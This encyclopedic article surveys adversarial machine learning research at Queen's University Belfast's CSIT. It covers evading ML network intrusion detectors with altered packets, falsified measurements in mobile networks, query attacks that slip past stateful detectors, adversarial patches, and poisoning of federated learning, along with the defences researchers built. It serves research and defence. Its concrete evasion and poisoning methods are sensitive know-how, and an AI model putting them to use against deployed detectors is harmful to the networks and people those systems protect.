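# Adversarial machine learning and AI security research at the Centre for Secure Information Technologies, Queen's University Belfast

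## The centre, its researchers and the attacks they study

The Centre for Secure Information Technologies (CSIT) is the cyber security research centre of Queen's University Belfast, in Northern Ireland. Some sources date its founding to 2008, when the award was made, and others to 2009, when the centre opened. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, gives the official account in *Northern Ireland cybersecurity centre gets UK government backing*. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, chose an institute at Queen's to host the new centre. It officially opened on 24 September 2009, according to the press release reprinted in Dark Reading's *New U.K. Cybersecurity Centre Opens Doors* (2009). Innovate UK also gives 2009 as the launch year.

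CSIT was one of seven Innovation and Knowledge Centres, which the government funds to turn emerging technologies into commercial products, and it is the one for cyber security. Its staff of about 90 has therefore included business development specialists as well as engineers and researchers. When it opened, EPSRC had put in £7 million, Innovate UK (then called the Technology Strategy Board) £2.5 million and the university £9 million. According to UKRI's *Building digital security systems to fight cybercrime*, core public funding, which at that point ran to 2021, was £9 million from EPSRC, £5 million from Innovate UK and £10 million from Invest Northern Ireland, the regional development agency. In 2023 a minister announced a further £18.9 million, some of it from companies. This money also pays for the Cyber-AI Hub, a programme of joint industry projects and postgraduate training.

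### Two lines of AI work

In 2009 the centre planned processors that could check as much internet traffic as 10,000 households use against written rules, and software that would analyse CCTV footage in real time. The centre's AI work still mainly uses network traffic and camera images, but by 2023 its researchers were applying trained models to both.

That work now has two lines: using machine learning to catch attackers and protecting machine learning from them. *Security Intelligence* (Martinez Del Rincon, Miller and colleagues, 2023), a slide deck from the CSIT group of that name, lists the first under "existing expertise", with examples including deep learning for malware analysis and data analytics for network intrusion. It lists "security of AI" under emerging research areas, along with adversarial attacks, adversarial training and federated learning (training one shared model from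 updates sent by many participants who keep their data private). The second line follows fairly naturally from the first, because once a network intrusion detection system (software that inspects network traffic and flags attacks) relies on a trained model, an intruder can attack the model.

Ihsen Alouani is the researcher whose work belongs most clearly to the second line. He describes himself on his web page as a senior lecturer at CSIT who focuses on securing machine learning. He joined in 2022 after five years as an associate professor in France, according to Sync NI's *Big Data Belfast 2025 Session Announcement 'From Lab to Launch'*, and he also runs UpperBound, a startup that builds frameworks for AI security. His 2021 papers on protecting neural networks with approximate or low-voltage hardware predate the move, so they are not CSIT work.

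Sandra Scott-Hayward, an associate professor at Queen's, came to the subject from networking. She began as an engineer in industry, including at Airbus. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile, *Dr Sandra Scott-Hayward*, lists her as a member of CSIT. Holyrood's conference biography, also titled *Dr Sandra Scott-Hayward*, describes her research as security for "softwarized" networks, in which software does jobs that dedicated equipment used to do.

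Paul Miller, the centre's deputy director, has applied AI to problems including Android malware, insider threats and network intrusion, and the security of AI is part of his main research focus, according to Holyrood's *Dr Paul Miller*. Jesus Martinez del Rincon was research director of the Security Intelligence group at the time of the 2023 slides, which also name Niall McLaughlin as a contributor. McLaughlin has since written a paper with Alouani and Jeonghwan Park for a 2025 computer vision conference on detecting an attack while the attacker is still probing the model.

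Máire O'Neill directs the centre, and London Tech Week's *Professor Maire O'Neill* still listed her as director in June 2026. Her own field is hardware security and applied cryptography. More than 100 million digital television decoders contain encryption hardware based on her research, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Máire O’Neill FREng*.

### How an adversarial example works

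An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a trained model gives the wrong answer. Write f for the model, x for the original input (a list of numbers called features) and y for its correct label. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e

Here e is the budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and ‖d‖ is the size of d, which researchers measure using one of several norms. The l∞ norm is the largest change to any single feature. The l2 norm is the straight-line distance between the old input and the new one, and the l0 norm is the number of features changed.

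*NetDiffuser* (2026), a paper on deceiving traffic detectors, gives a targeted version of the problem. The attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the model should give, which for an intruder is "benign", and minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the size of the change, multiplied by a constant that sets how much size matters. The second is a loss, a number that shrinks as the model's output gets closer to the chosen label.

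*NetDiffuser* credits the term "adversarial example" to Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes to an input could mislead a classifier. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) dates the discovery in images to 2013 and credits both Szegedy's group and Biggio's. Attacks on learning systems in general are older. The 2017 survey *Wild Patterns* is subtitled "Ten Years After the Rise of Adversarial Machine Learning".

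A small case shows the mechanism. Take a detector with two features, each running from 0 to 1. It computes the score

s(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ − 1.1

and flags traffic as malicious when the score is above zero. A malicious flow (the traffic of one connection) has x = (0.5, 0.3). Its score is 1.0 + 0.3 − 1.1 = 0.2, so the detector flags it.

An attacker with a budget of e = 0.1 in the l∞ norm can change each feature by up to 0.1. Both weights are positive, so the attacker lowers the score most by reducing both features by the full amount. The new input is (0.4, 0.2) and its score is 0.8 + 0.2 − 1.1 = −0.1, so the detector lets it through.

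Such a budget can shift a linear score by at most e times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This flow needed a shift of just over 0.2, so any budget above about 0.067 would have been enough. With e = 0.05, the score falls only to 0.05 and the attack fails.

The same sum helps explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image has 784 features. If each weight has size 1, a budget of 0.01 can shift the score by 7.84, although no pixel changes by more than a hundredth of its range.

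Neural networks are not linear, but an attacker who has the model can compute its gradient, which shows how a small change to each feature would raise or lower the loss. One efficient method described in *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* takes a single step in the gradient's direction, changing each feature by at most e. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and moves the input back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. In the two-feature case, the gradient points the same way everywhere, so one step gives the best attack.

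### The other attacks, and two terms for defences

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Most of the terms relevant to the Belfast work apply to the same toy detector.

Lowering the two features was an evasion attack because the model was already in use and the attacker changed only its input. It was also a white-box attack because the attacker knew the weights. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, but can still easily work out the toy detector's weights if it returns its score. The inputs (0.5, 0.3), (0.6, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.4) score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and the attacker can calculate both weights from the differences. Real models take far more queries, and an intruder outside a network will rarely see a score, usually learning at most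 whether the connection went through.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data or updates a model learns from, or the measurements a system relies on. If the attacker adds enough mislabelled flows to the training data to move the detector's constant from −1.1 to −1.4, the original flow scores −0.1 and passes without being altered.

In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker often infers this from the model's confidence, which tends to be higher on records it was trained on. If a hospital trained the model on patients with one disease, knowing that a person's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

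A threat model is a description of what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In the worked example, the attacker knew the weights, could change each feature by up to 0.1 and wanted the label "benign". Attack success rates mean little without a threat model, because a detector that is easy to evade for someone who knows its weights may be much harder to evade for someone who can only send it traffic.

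Adversarial training, the defence that comes up most often, means training a model on adversarial examples with correct labels so that it resists them. In this example, the defender would add (0.4, 0.2) to the training set, labelled malicious, and retrain the detector. This moves the boundary, but benign traffic near it may now set off alarms. Adversarial training also does not guarantee protection against changes that are larger than, or different from, those in the training set.

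An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it must beat. Alouani's page describes an example in which the defence looks for image patches with unusually high entropy (roughly, visual disorder), so the attacker designs patches under an entropy limit. Any defence needs this kind of test, because a real attacker may well find out how it works.

### Why a pixel budget does not suit network traffic

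An attacker who alters an image wants it to look unchanged to a person. A budget that sets a small limit on the change to each pixel is a reasonable approximation of that. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* cites a limit of 0.3 in the l∞ norm for projected gradient descent.

Nobody looks at a network flow in this way, and how much its features change matters little in itself. The intruder must instead ensure that the changed flow is still valid traffic and still does its harm.

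Suppose that in the toy detector x₁ is the packet rate and x₂ the average packet size, and that the attack is a flood that overwhelms its target with the number of packets. Suppose also that the flood works only if x₁ is at least 0.5. The earlier adversarial example, (0.4, 0.2), still fools the detector but no longer overwhelms the target. With x₁ fixed at 0.5, the intruder has to bring x₂ below 0.1 to avoid detection. Cutting x₂ from 0.3 to 0.05 gives a score of 1.0 + 0.05 − 1.1 = −0.05, so the flood evades the detector at full strength. That change of 0.25 is two and a half times the budget, so the pixel-style limit rules out this working attack even though it allowed the earlier, useless one.

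*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) makes a related argument against using most norms for non-image data. Distances are not uniform across the features of such data, so a single figure that combines or compares them has no clear meaning. The paper prefers the l0 norm, which counts the altered features, because which features an attacker can alter matters more than how far every feature can move. By that measure, the successful flood has a size of 1. The count does not identify the features, so it still needs a list of what the attacker can and cannot alter.

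Part of that list comes from the network protocols. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020) points out that an intruder must obey TCP/IP, the rules by which computers exchange packets, or the attack cannot happen. A feature vector with a negative port number would be "manifestly adversarial", and a defender could reject it without any machine learning. The intruder also cannot edit the feature vector directly, because the detector's software computes it from the packets the intruder sends. A change to the features is therefore usable only if some real sequence of packets produces it.

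*Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (2024) turns such limits into a procedure. For each type of attack, some features must stay constant for the attack to keep working. Others can change only within a valid range, so the method clips any value outside it. Features also depend on one another. In the toy case, bytes per second equals packet rate times packet size, so if the detector also measured bytes per second, shrinking the packets would lower that figure too. An attack that changed only one of the two would describe traffic that cannot exist.

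It is harder to establish whether the changed flow still does harm. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* states that validating this requires replaying the flow and observing what it does, which can be impossible because intrusion datasets do not always include the original packet captures. The paper instead uses the values in the data. In NSL-KDD, a widely used intrusion dataset, each class of traffic has its own range of packet rates, and such ranges can limit what an altered flow may look like. This is a sensible fallback, but it gives weaker evidence than a replay, because a flow inside the right range only resembles a working attack.

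## Attacks on models that monitor networks

An attacker who alters packets instead of feature vectors produces traffic that can exist on a real network. Aiken and Scott-Hayward (2019) built a detector, Neptune, as a target and then wrote a tool, Hydra, that alters packets to get malicious traffic past it.

### Neptune and Hydra

Neptune monitors a software-defined network, in which a central controller determines where switches send packets, instead of each switch or router determining this itself as in a conventional network. The controller can therefore gather data from across the network, which helps a detector. Neptune feeds features of each traffic flow to a machine learning classifier.

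The attack was a SYN flood, a type of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines overwhelm a target. To open a TCP connection, a client sends a SYN packet. The server replies and reserves a place in its connection table while it waits for the client to finish connecting. In a SYN flood the clients never finish, so the table fills and real users cannot connect.

*GADoT* (Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues, 2022), a later paper on defending such detectors, lists the three features that Hydra changed: payload size (how much data each packet carries), packet rate and the volume of traffic flowing in both directions. The first two closely resemble the features of the toy detector above. An attacker can change all three in live traffic and the flood will still work, because it depends on the SYN packets arriving, not on how much padding they carry.

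Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) note in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that Hydra's attacker cannot see the training data, inspect the model or observe its output. The attacker only needs to know some of the features the detector uses, which an expert can probably guess. This is less access than a black-box attacker normally has.

Changing a few features cut Neptune's detection of one specific SYN flood from 100% to 0% across several classifiers. Abdelaty and colleagues report that k-nearest neighbours, which gives a flow the most common label among its closest matches in the training data, was more robust than the others.

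Apruzzese and colleagues report a much smaller fall for the same paper, from 99.9% to 70%. The 0% applies to a single flood and only to some of the classifiers, so the two figures probably describe different tests, and the 0% is best read as a worst case.

Aiken and Scott-Hayward also recommended ways to harden the classifiers. Their results themselves suggest that a classification should not depend heavily on a few features that the sender can freely change.

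### LUCID, a lighter detector

The next target was LUCID, a neural network that detects DDoS attacks and is designed for hardware with little computing power. Doriguzzi-Corin (2020) presented it in a paper written with researchers from CSIT. LUCID matched the accuracy of the best existing detectors and cut processing time by a factor of 40.

LUCID uses a convolutional neural network, a design best known from image recognition, and treats a flow rather like a small image. In the version that Abdelaty and colleagues tested, each flow becomes a grid of 10 rows and 11 columns. Each row represents one packet from a ten-second window, and the columns hold the packet's properties, such as its arrival time, length or flags (single bits that carry instructions). The software cuts flows off after ten packets and pads shorter ones with rows of zeros.

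A flow in a SYN flood has only one or two packets, so nearly all of its grid is zeros, whereas benign flows are longer on average. An attacker can exploit this difference by sending dummy packets from the same address and port to fill the empty rows.

Abdelaty and colleagues tried this and several other disguises on LUCID, using a program that builds real packets. The simplest was to give a random value to the bit in each packet that tells routers not to split it up. LUCID then missed 50.7% of the flood. A miss rate so close to half suggests that the detector treated one value of that bit as a near-certain sign of benign traffic.

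A second kind of attack, the HTTP GET flood, overwhelms a web server with page requests. Disguising the flood with random delays between packets raised the share that the LUCID detector missed from about 0.1% to 61.5%.

### How GADoT retrains the detector

GADoT, which the team presented at a 2021 conference, is a form of adversarial training that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to produce its disguised examples. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into fake samples, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. As both improve, the fakes come to resemble the real data.

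The team trained the GAN on benign traffic only, then discarded the discriminator. The generator turns 20 random numbers into a fake benign flow in LUCID's 10-by-11 format. GADoT then makes a separate copy of the training data for each feature, such as packet length, and replaces that feature's values in every attack sample with values from the fake benign flows. For the number of packets, it instead fills the empty rows with fake benign packets.

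All the altered attack samples keep the label "attack". The team added them to the original data, duplicated benign samples until the two classes were equal in size, and retrained LUCID on the result. The detector keeps the same architecture, so it runs as fast as before.

Some of these training samples could never occur on a network, because GADoT changes a packet's length without changing the length of the TCP segment inside it. That would be a serious flaw in an attack, but it matters less in training data when the test uses real packets, as GADoT's did.

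The team compared GADoT with two simpler methods of adversarial training. One copied feature values from real benign flows without using a GAN. The other used the fast gradient sign method, the single-step gradient attack described earlier. The table shows the percentage of attack samples that LUCID missed before and after each kind of retraining.

| Change to the attack traffic | No retraining | GADoT | Real benign values | Gradient method |
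| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SYN flood: "do not fragment" bit set at random | 50.7 | 0.03 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| SYN flood: random payload | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SYN flood: repeated SYN packets | 8.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SYN flood: dummy packets | 34.9 | 0 | 3.8 | 14.9 |
| SYN flood: bit, payload and repeats | 53.7 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| SYN flood: bit, payload and dummy packets | 58.4 | 0 | 4.3 | 56.6 |
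| HTTP flood: random delays | 61.5 | 1.8 | 16.6 | 31.2 |
| HTTP flood: packets split up | 10.2 | 0 | 1.1 | 20.2 |

The gradient method did poorly and made the detector worse against split packets. It keeps every change small, as a pixel budget does, while an attacker who delays or pads packets makes large changes to a few features. Copying real benign values worked much better but did nothing against the random bit. Abdelaty and colleagues attribute this failure to values missing from the benign samples. They say they used a GAN because its output is more varied.

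A DDoS attacker can respond to a better detector by sending more traffic. If the miss rates held at higher volume, the attacker would have to send about 35 times as many delayed HTTP flows to get the same number past the retrained LUCID as past the original.

It increased false alarms in the detection of SYN floods. On undisguised floods, precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) fell from 99.85% to 97.39%. If the test data had equal numbers of benign and attack samples, as the training data did, the share of benign samples setting off an alarm rose from about 0.15% to 2.7%. On a network with a million benign flows a day, that would mean roughly 27,000 false alarms instead of 1,500. The precision of the HTTP flood detector rose slightly.

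The larger weakness is that none of the eight tests was an adaptive attack. Abdelaty and colleagues fixed the types of change in advance and mostly set the values at random, yet they conclude that GADoT's training data covers the changes that attackers might exploit. An attacker who studied the retrained detector might well find a disguise that works better than the ones tested.

### Could a real attacker do this?

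These results are now five to seven years old, and the main objection to this kind of research is nearly as old. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the attacks that researchers had published up to March 2021 and concluded that many assumed powers no real intruder would have. They divide those powers into five:

- access to the training data, to read it or to change it
- knowledge of the features
- knowledge of the trained model
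- feedback on the detector's verdicts
- the level at which the attacker makes changes, either in the traffic itself or directly in the feature vector

Changing the feature vector directly is among the least realistic attacks, since an intruder with enough control over the defences to do that does not need adversarial examples. An attacker is also unlikely to have white-box knowledge of the detector, since it is one of the best-protected machines on a network.

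Attackers have difficulty getting feedback because a detector that flags a flow alerts the security staff, not the sender. An attacker can learn the result if the system automatically blocks whatever it flags, or can buy the same commercial product and test it in private. Otherwise, the attacker has to wait for the defenders to react, and every test sends more suspicious traffic. Some attacks need few tests, however. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a learning agent that got botnet traffic (from machines under an attacker's remote control) past a detector in almost 80% of cases after a few dozen queries. They consider this attack realistic, though less feasible than Hydra.

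Researchers reverse-engineered the phishing filter in Google's Chrome browser by visiting web pages they had made and checking which ones set off a warning. They then disguised a malicious page so that its score fell from 0.99 to 0.45. Because the filter runs on the user's own computer, they could run as many tests as they liked, which an outsider probing a company's network cannot do.

In their review, Apruzzese and colleagues used Aiken and Scott-Hayward's Belfast paper as a case study and called its scenario "complete and realistic". GADoT similarly assumes that the attacker has no access to the detector, guesses the features from published research and changes only packets. A DDoS attacker can also get crude feedback by checking whether the target website is still up.

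But floods are an easy case because the sender of a SYN packet writes most of the fields that the detector reads, so turning a desired feature value into a packet takes little work. This is much harder for most intrusions, and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023, revised March 2026) calls it the inverse feature-mapping problem. The closest traffic to the desired values that the attacker can actually send may no longer fool the model.

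The same paper criticises existing work on real-traffic attacks for not checking whether the altered traffic still does harm. This criticism applies in part to GADoT. The team kept the essential parts of each flood intact, so it would probably still work, but they measured only what LUCID detected and not whether a server went down. Floods with added delays are less certain to work, because delays slow each flow and the attacker may need more machines to compensate.

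### What retraining changes

Most published attacks also target a fixed model, but operators often retrain their detectors as traffic changes. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical* reports that continual retraining can weaken evasion attacks even without adversarial training. This is probably because retraining moves the boundary between benign and malicious traffic. Malicious traffic altered just enough to pass as benign before retraining may be detected afterward, and an attacker without feedback will not know.

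It is less clear how much this would help against Hydra or the GADoT disguises. They make attack traffic look like ordinary traffic in a few respects, and do not depend on the exact position of a boundary. Retraining on more ordinary traffic would not necessarily teach a detector to ignore those similarities. GADoT's retraining worked because the new data contained correctly labelled disguised attacks.

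Retraining also creates a risk that an intruder already inside the network will move from evading the model to poisoning it, by generating traffic in the hope that it ends up in the next training set. Apruzzese and colleagues think this is impractical for an intruder who cannot see the training data, because the intruder cannot tell whether the planted traffic was included.

Researchers are still working on both attacks and defences. NetDiffuser (2026) attacks traffic detectors, while *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) cites GADoT and also uses a GAN to strengthen a DDoS detector. *Formally Verifying Robustness and Generalisation of Network Intrusion Detection Models* aims to avoid the usual cycle of training a detector on known attacks and then generating new variants that defeat it. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a model gives the right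 answer for every input in a defined set, so it does not depend on guessing which variants to test. The proof covers only that set, so researchers still have to define it to include what attackers will really send.

The 2019 and 2021 results show that a detector with near-perfect test scores can fail against simple changes to real packets. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen to a deployed detector that is regularly retrained and backed by other defences.

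### False measurements in mobile networks

Some attackers can mislead a system without disguising anything, because it relies on reports from the attackers themselves. This can happen in an open radio access network (O-RAN), a newer way of building the part of a mobile network that connects phones to masts. Operators have traditionally bought this equipment as a closed package from one supplier. O-RAN splits it into parts with open interfaces between them, so that the parts can come from different companies.

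A central controller runs small applications, called xApps, that manage the radio network. One xApp steers traffic by deciding which cell (the area that one set of antennas covers) should serve each phone. It uses key performance indicators (KPIs), measurements that the base stations send to the controller over an interface called E2.

In *KPI Poisoning*, Alimohammadi, Chatzimiltis and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when those measurements are false. They work at the University of Surrey, not in Belfast, although CSIT's Cyber-AI Hub has its own 5G project. They consider attackers who forge messages on the E2 interface or take over equipment that sends them. These attackers do not touch the xApp or its training data. The xApp works correctly but makes a bad decision because its inputs are wrong.

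*Rogue Cell* (2025) measured the effect on traffic steering. The attacker is a cell in a network shared by several operators that don't fully trust one another. The cell falsifies its reports so that the xApp sends it more phones. In simulation, it received on average 248.5% more phones than it should have.

This attack is realistic by the standards of Apruzzese and colleagues. The cell needs no separate feedback channel because it can count the phones that connect to it. It also has no inverse mapping problem, because the numbers it sends are themselves the features and it can set them to any values.

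Both groups defend the network by checking the reports before an xApp uses them. Alimohammadi and colleagues look for values that do not fit, using a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a neural network designed for sequences. *KPI Poisoning* gives detection rates of 62% to 99% in their emulated network. Falsifications were easier to detect when they were larger or when the detector had a longer series of reports to examine. An attacker trying to avoid detection would therefore keep the falsifications small, so it matters how much damage small ones can do.

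The detector in *Rogue Cell* classified reports as trusted or untrusted with 99.2% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.978. The F1 score combines precision with the share of attacks caught. If both figures describe the same test and the F1 score is for untrusted reports, about 18% of the reports were malicious. Malicious reports would usually be far rarer in a real network, so a larger share of the detector's alarms would be false.

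Checking also takes time, and the controller's decision loops run from about ten milliseconds to one second. *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework for Securing Near-Real-Time Operations in Open RAN* (2025) combines an LSTM detector with two other safeguards, one that inspects E2 messages and one that checks whether an xApp has been tampered with. On a test network with 500 phones and other devices, the safeguards added less than 80 milliseconds. That is acceptable in a one-second loop, but a delay close to 80 milliseconds would be far too long for the fastest loops.

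The O-RAN Alliance (2026), which writes the specifications for these networks, lists data poisoning prevention, adversarial training and retraining among its security measures for AI. Adversarial training will probably help least against a cell that sends false reports, since these can be identical to what a cell reporting accurately might send. To detect false reports, the controller needs independent evidence, such as measurements from phones or neighbouring cells.

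## Attacks on image classifiers and jointly trained models

A small change to an image's pixels still leaves a valid image, so an attacker of an image classifier does not face the constraint of keeping network traffic valid. The harder part is finding a change that fools the classifier. A company that offers a classifier as an online service keeps the weights private, so a customer can only mount a black-box attack. This takes a large number of queries, which the company can monitor.

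### Refining an image by queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* describes a version of the attack that needs only the model's labels. For example, to make a picture that looks like a dog but that the model labels "cat", the attacker starts with a real photograph of a cat and changes it in small steps towards a photograph of a dog, keeping only the steps after which the model still labels it "cat". After enough steps, the picture is almost identical to the dog photograph.

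The attacker needs a good direction for each step but can't compute the gradient without the model's weights. Instead, the attacker estimates it by adding faint random noise to the current image, querying the model and repeating this with fresh noise. The estimate is an average of the noise patterns, with more weight on those that helped. Researchers call this zeroth-order optimisation because it uses only the model's outputs. *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) reports that HopSkipJump, a well-known attack of this kind, uses 96% of its queries for these estimates.

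All those queries are slight variations on one image, so a stateful defence keeps a record of recent queries and looks for ones that are too alike. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced the idea. It uses a neural network to reduce each image to a list of numbers, then measures how far that list is from those of the nearest earlier queries. *Blacklight* (2020) needs less computation. It reduces each query to a fingerprint of short codes and flags the query if enough of the codes match an earlier fingerprint. A third defence, PIHA, uses a different kind of image fingerprint.

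Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* that such defences trade detection against false alarms. A looser definition of "too alike" catches more attackers, but also flags more customers who happen to send similar pictures.

An adaptive attack called OARS can also evade these defences more directly. It uses its first queries to find how different two images must be to avoid detection, then adds enough noise to stay beyond that limit. In tests by Park and colleagues, four versions of OARS succeeded 71% to 100% of the time against Blacklight and PIHA.

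### Comparing the updates instead of the images

Park had already worked on the attacking side, publishing a black-box attack with Miller and McLaughlin in 2024, according to ML Anthology. The defence in *Mind the Gap* ignores how alike the images are and looks at how each query differs from the one before. For three queries in a row, x₁, x₂ and x₃, the two updates are

d₁ = x₂ − x₁ and d₂ = x₃ − x₂

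and their "delta similarity" is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if both updates point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

An attacker estimating a gradient can be detected because the cosine between successive updates is about −0.5, whatever the image or model. The attacker sends x + u₁, x + u₂ and x + u₃, where x is the current image and each u is fresh random noise. Subtracting each query from the next cancels the image and leaves the updates u₂ − u₁ and u₃ − u₂. Because an image has thousands of dimensions, the noise patterns are almost exactly at right angles to one another and almost equal in length. If that length is r, the dot product of the two updates is about −r² and each update has a length of about √2 × r, so the cosine is about −r² / 2r² = −0.5.

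Park and colleagues do find a peak at −0.5 for HopSkipJump. Another attack, NES, adds each noise pattern to the image and then subtracts it. The same arithmetic gives −0.71 for NES, which matches its peak. Unrelated photographs should also average near −0.5, but they are not pure noise and their values spread widely, so the defence has to use the whole distribution and not just its average.

The detector, GWAD, sorts the latest 256 values into a histogram, and a small neural network uses its shape to detect attacks and identify which attack is being used. The team trained it on attacks against one model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They tested it on a different CIFAR-10 model and on a model for ImageNet, a much larger collection. Each of six attacks could use up to 5,000 queries per image. GWAD detected at least 99.4% of the attack queries in every case. Its largest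 lead over the other detectors was on the Boundary Attack, where it detected 99.98% of queries, compared with 24% for Blacklight and 38% for PIHA. It also detected two attacks that were not in its training data.

Three of the four versions of OARS never succeeded, and the fourth succeeded 5% of the time. This makes sense because OARS evades the older defences by using larger noise, and a cosine depends on the angle between two updates, not their length.

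False alarms depended heavily on the images legitimate users sent. GWAD raised none on shuffled CIFAR-10 images or on street scenes filmed from a car. Its false alarm rate was 1.3% on aerial night-time images, but 18% on heads cropped from consecutive film frames, which are nearly identical. Blacklight and PIHA did worse on those images, at 25% and 26%, but 18% would still be far too high for a service that processes this kind of video.

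The team also attacked GWAD with full knowledge of how it works, mixing harmless images in with the attack queries. GWAD's detection rate stayed at 100% with up to 1.5 harmless images per attack query, then fell to about 80% at two and almost zero at ten. Adding harmless images also increases the number of queries an attacker needs, in one case from 2,221 to 7,095 with 2.5 harmless images per attack query.

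In response, the team added a screener and called the result GWAD+. The screener reduces each query to a tiny outline drawing, compares it with those of the previous 100 queries, and passes the query to GWAD only if its drawing resembles one of them. With ten harmless images per attack query, the detection rate went back up to at least 99.2%.

The screener is probably now the weakest point, because it relies on similarity between images, the signal that OARS avoids. An attacker might use noise heavy enough to break up the outlines, so that the screener discards the attack queries as harmless. Filler images that resemble one another might also pass the screener and dilute the histogram. The main tests of GWAD+ used ordinary attacks with filler, so they do not show whether either method would work.

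A real service also has to decide whose queries to put in one sequence. If it pools all customers, their queries act as filler between the attacker's. If it tracks each account separately, an attacker who needs 2,221 queries could spread them over nine accounts, and none would fill a 256-value histogram. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) also uses the sequence of queries, but it links each query to earlier ones in a graph, partly to catch attacks that pause and resume over a long period.

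### Adversarial patches

Monitoring queries does not help if the attacker prepares the whole attack in advance on a copy of the model or a similar one. Attackers can make adversarial patches this way. A patch is a pattern that someone can print and wear, hold up or stick to a wall so that a camera system misreads the scene. The attacker cannot change every pixel the camera records, but can change those in a small area as much as necessary, so a limit on the change to each pixel does not describe this attack. Alouani has worked on both patch attacks and defences against them, and one of his 2024 papers presents a patch that helps people evade person-detection software.

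His defence, Jedi, which he and several colleagues presented in 2023, starts from the observation that patches are visually busy. Shannon's entropy puts a number on this. For a small window of an image, let pᵢ be the share of pixels that have brightness i. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In a 16-pixel window on a blank wall, all the pixels have the same brightness, so the only share is 1 and H = 0. If a window on brickwork has eight pixels of one shade, four of another, and two each of two others, then H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. If every pixel has its own shade, H = 4 bits, the maximum for 16 pixels.

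Adversarial patches tend to be near the top of this scale, probably because a small area has to carry enough signal to outweigh the rest of the image. According to Alouani, this is true even of "naturalistic" patches, which attackers design to look like ordinary objects.

*SpaNN* (2025), a later paper on detecting several patches at once, presents Jedi's procedure as an algorithm. Jedi slides a window across the image and records the entropy at each position to produce a heat map. It then sets values below a threshold to zero. The threshold depends on the image and on how entropy is distributed in clean images.

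The remaining high-entropy areas are usually ragged, since a patch can have smooth spots and a normal scene can have busy ones. Jedi therefore passes the map through an autoencoder, a neural network that here fills in the whole patch region from the high-entropy fragments. Jedi then removes that region from the image, paints over the gap and gives the repaired image to the classifier. The *SpaNN* version treats a change of label after the repair as a detected attack.

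Jedi requires no change to the classifier, so an operator can add it to a model bought from someone else. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that Jedi detected an average of 90% of patches across several benchmarks and, at best, restored the right answer in 94% of successful attacks.

The Jedi team also tried the adaptive attack mentioned earlier, generating patches under an entropy limit to keep them below the threshold. The patches escaped detection but no longer fooled the model. Alouani calls this a "lose-lose game" in the defender's favour.

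If this holds generally, the defence is much stronger than most, because an attacker cannot hide the patch without making it ineffective. But the evidence is from 2023 and comes from the people who built the defence. Their search found no effective low-entropy patch, but a different search method might. The threshold may also be easier to stay under in some places than in others. A patch that stands out against a bare corridor might not stand out against foliage or a crowd, which also have high entropy.

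Researchers still treat entropy as a useful signal. *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) cites entropy as a way to find and remove patches, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a patch defence for a newer type of image model, cites Jedi. These citations don't test Jedi's robustness, so an operator considering it today would want an independent team to run a new adaptive attack against it.

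### Poisoning a jointly trained model

In federated learning, an attacker can interfere earlier, during training. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients. Each client trains it further on its own private data and sends back the changed weights. The server combines these into a new model and starts another round.

The simplest way to combine the clients' models is to average each weight. However, a malicious client can report any values, like the rogue cell in a mobile network. If nine clients send values close to 0.50 for some weight and the malicious one sends 1.50, the average is about 0.60, so one client has raised it by about a fifth.

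Robust aggregation tries to limit the damage by ignoring outliers. The server can use the median of each weight, which in this example stays at about 0.50, or a trimmed mean, which drops the few highest and lowest values before averaging. It can also judge each client's model as a whole. Krum adds up the squared distances from each model to its nearest neighbours and adopts the model with the smallest total. Multi-Krum averages the few models with the smallest totals.

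All these rules rely on a malicious update looking unusual. If the tenth client sends 0.53 instead of 1.50, a filter is unlikely to reject it. The average moves only to 0.503, but tiny shifts in a very large number of weights can add up, just as tiny changes to pixels do in an adversarial image.

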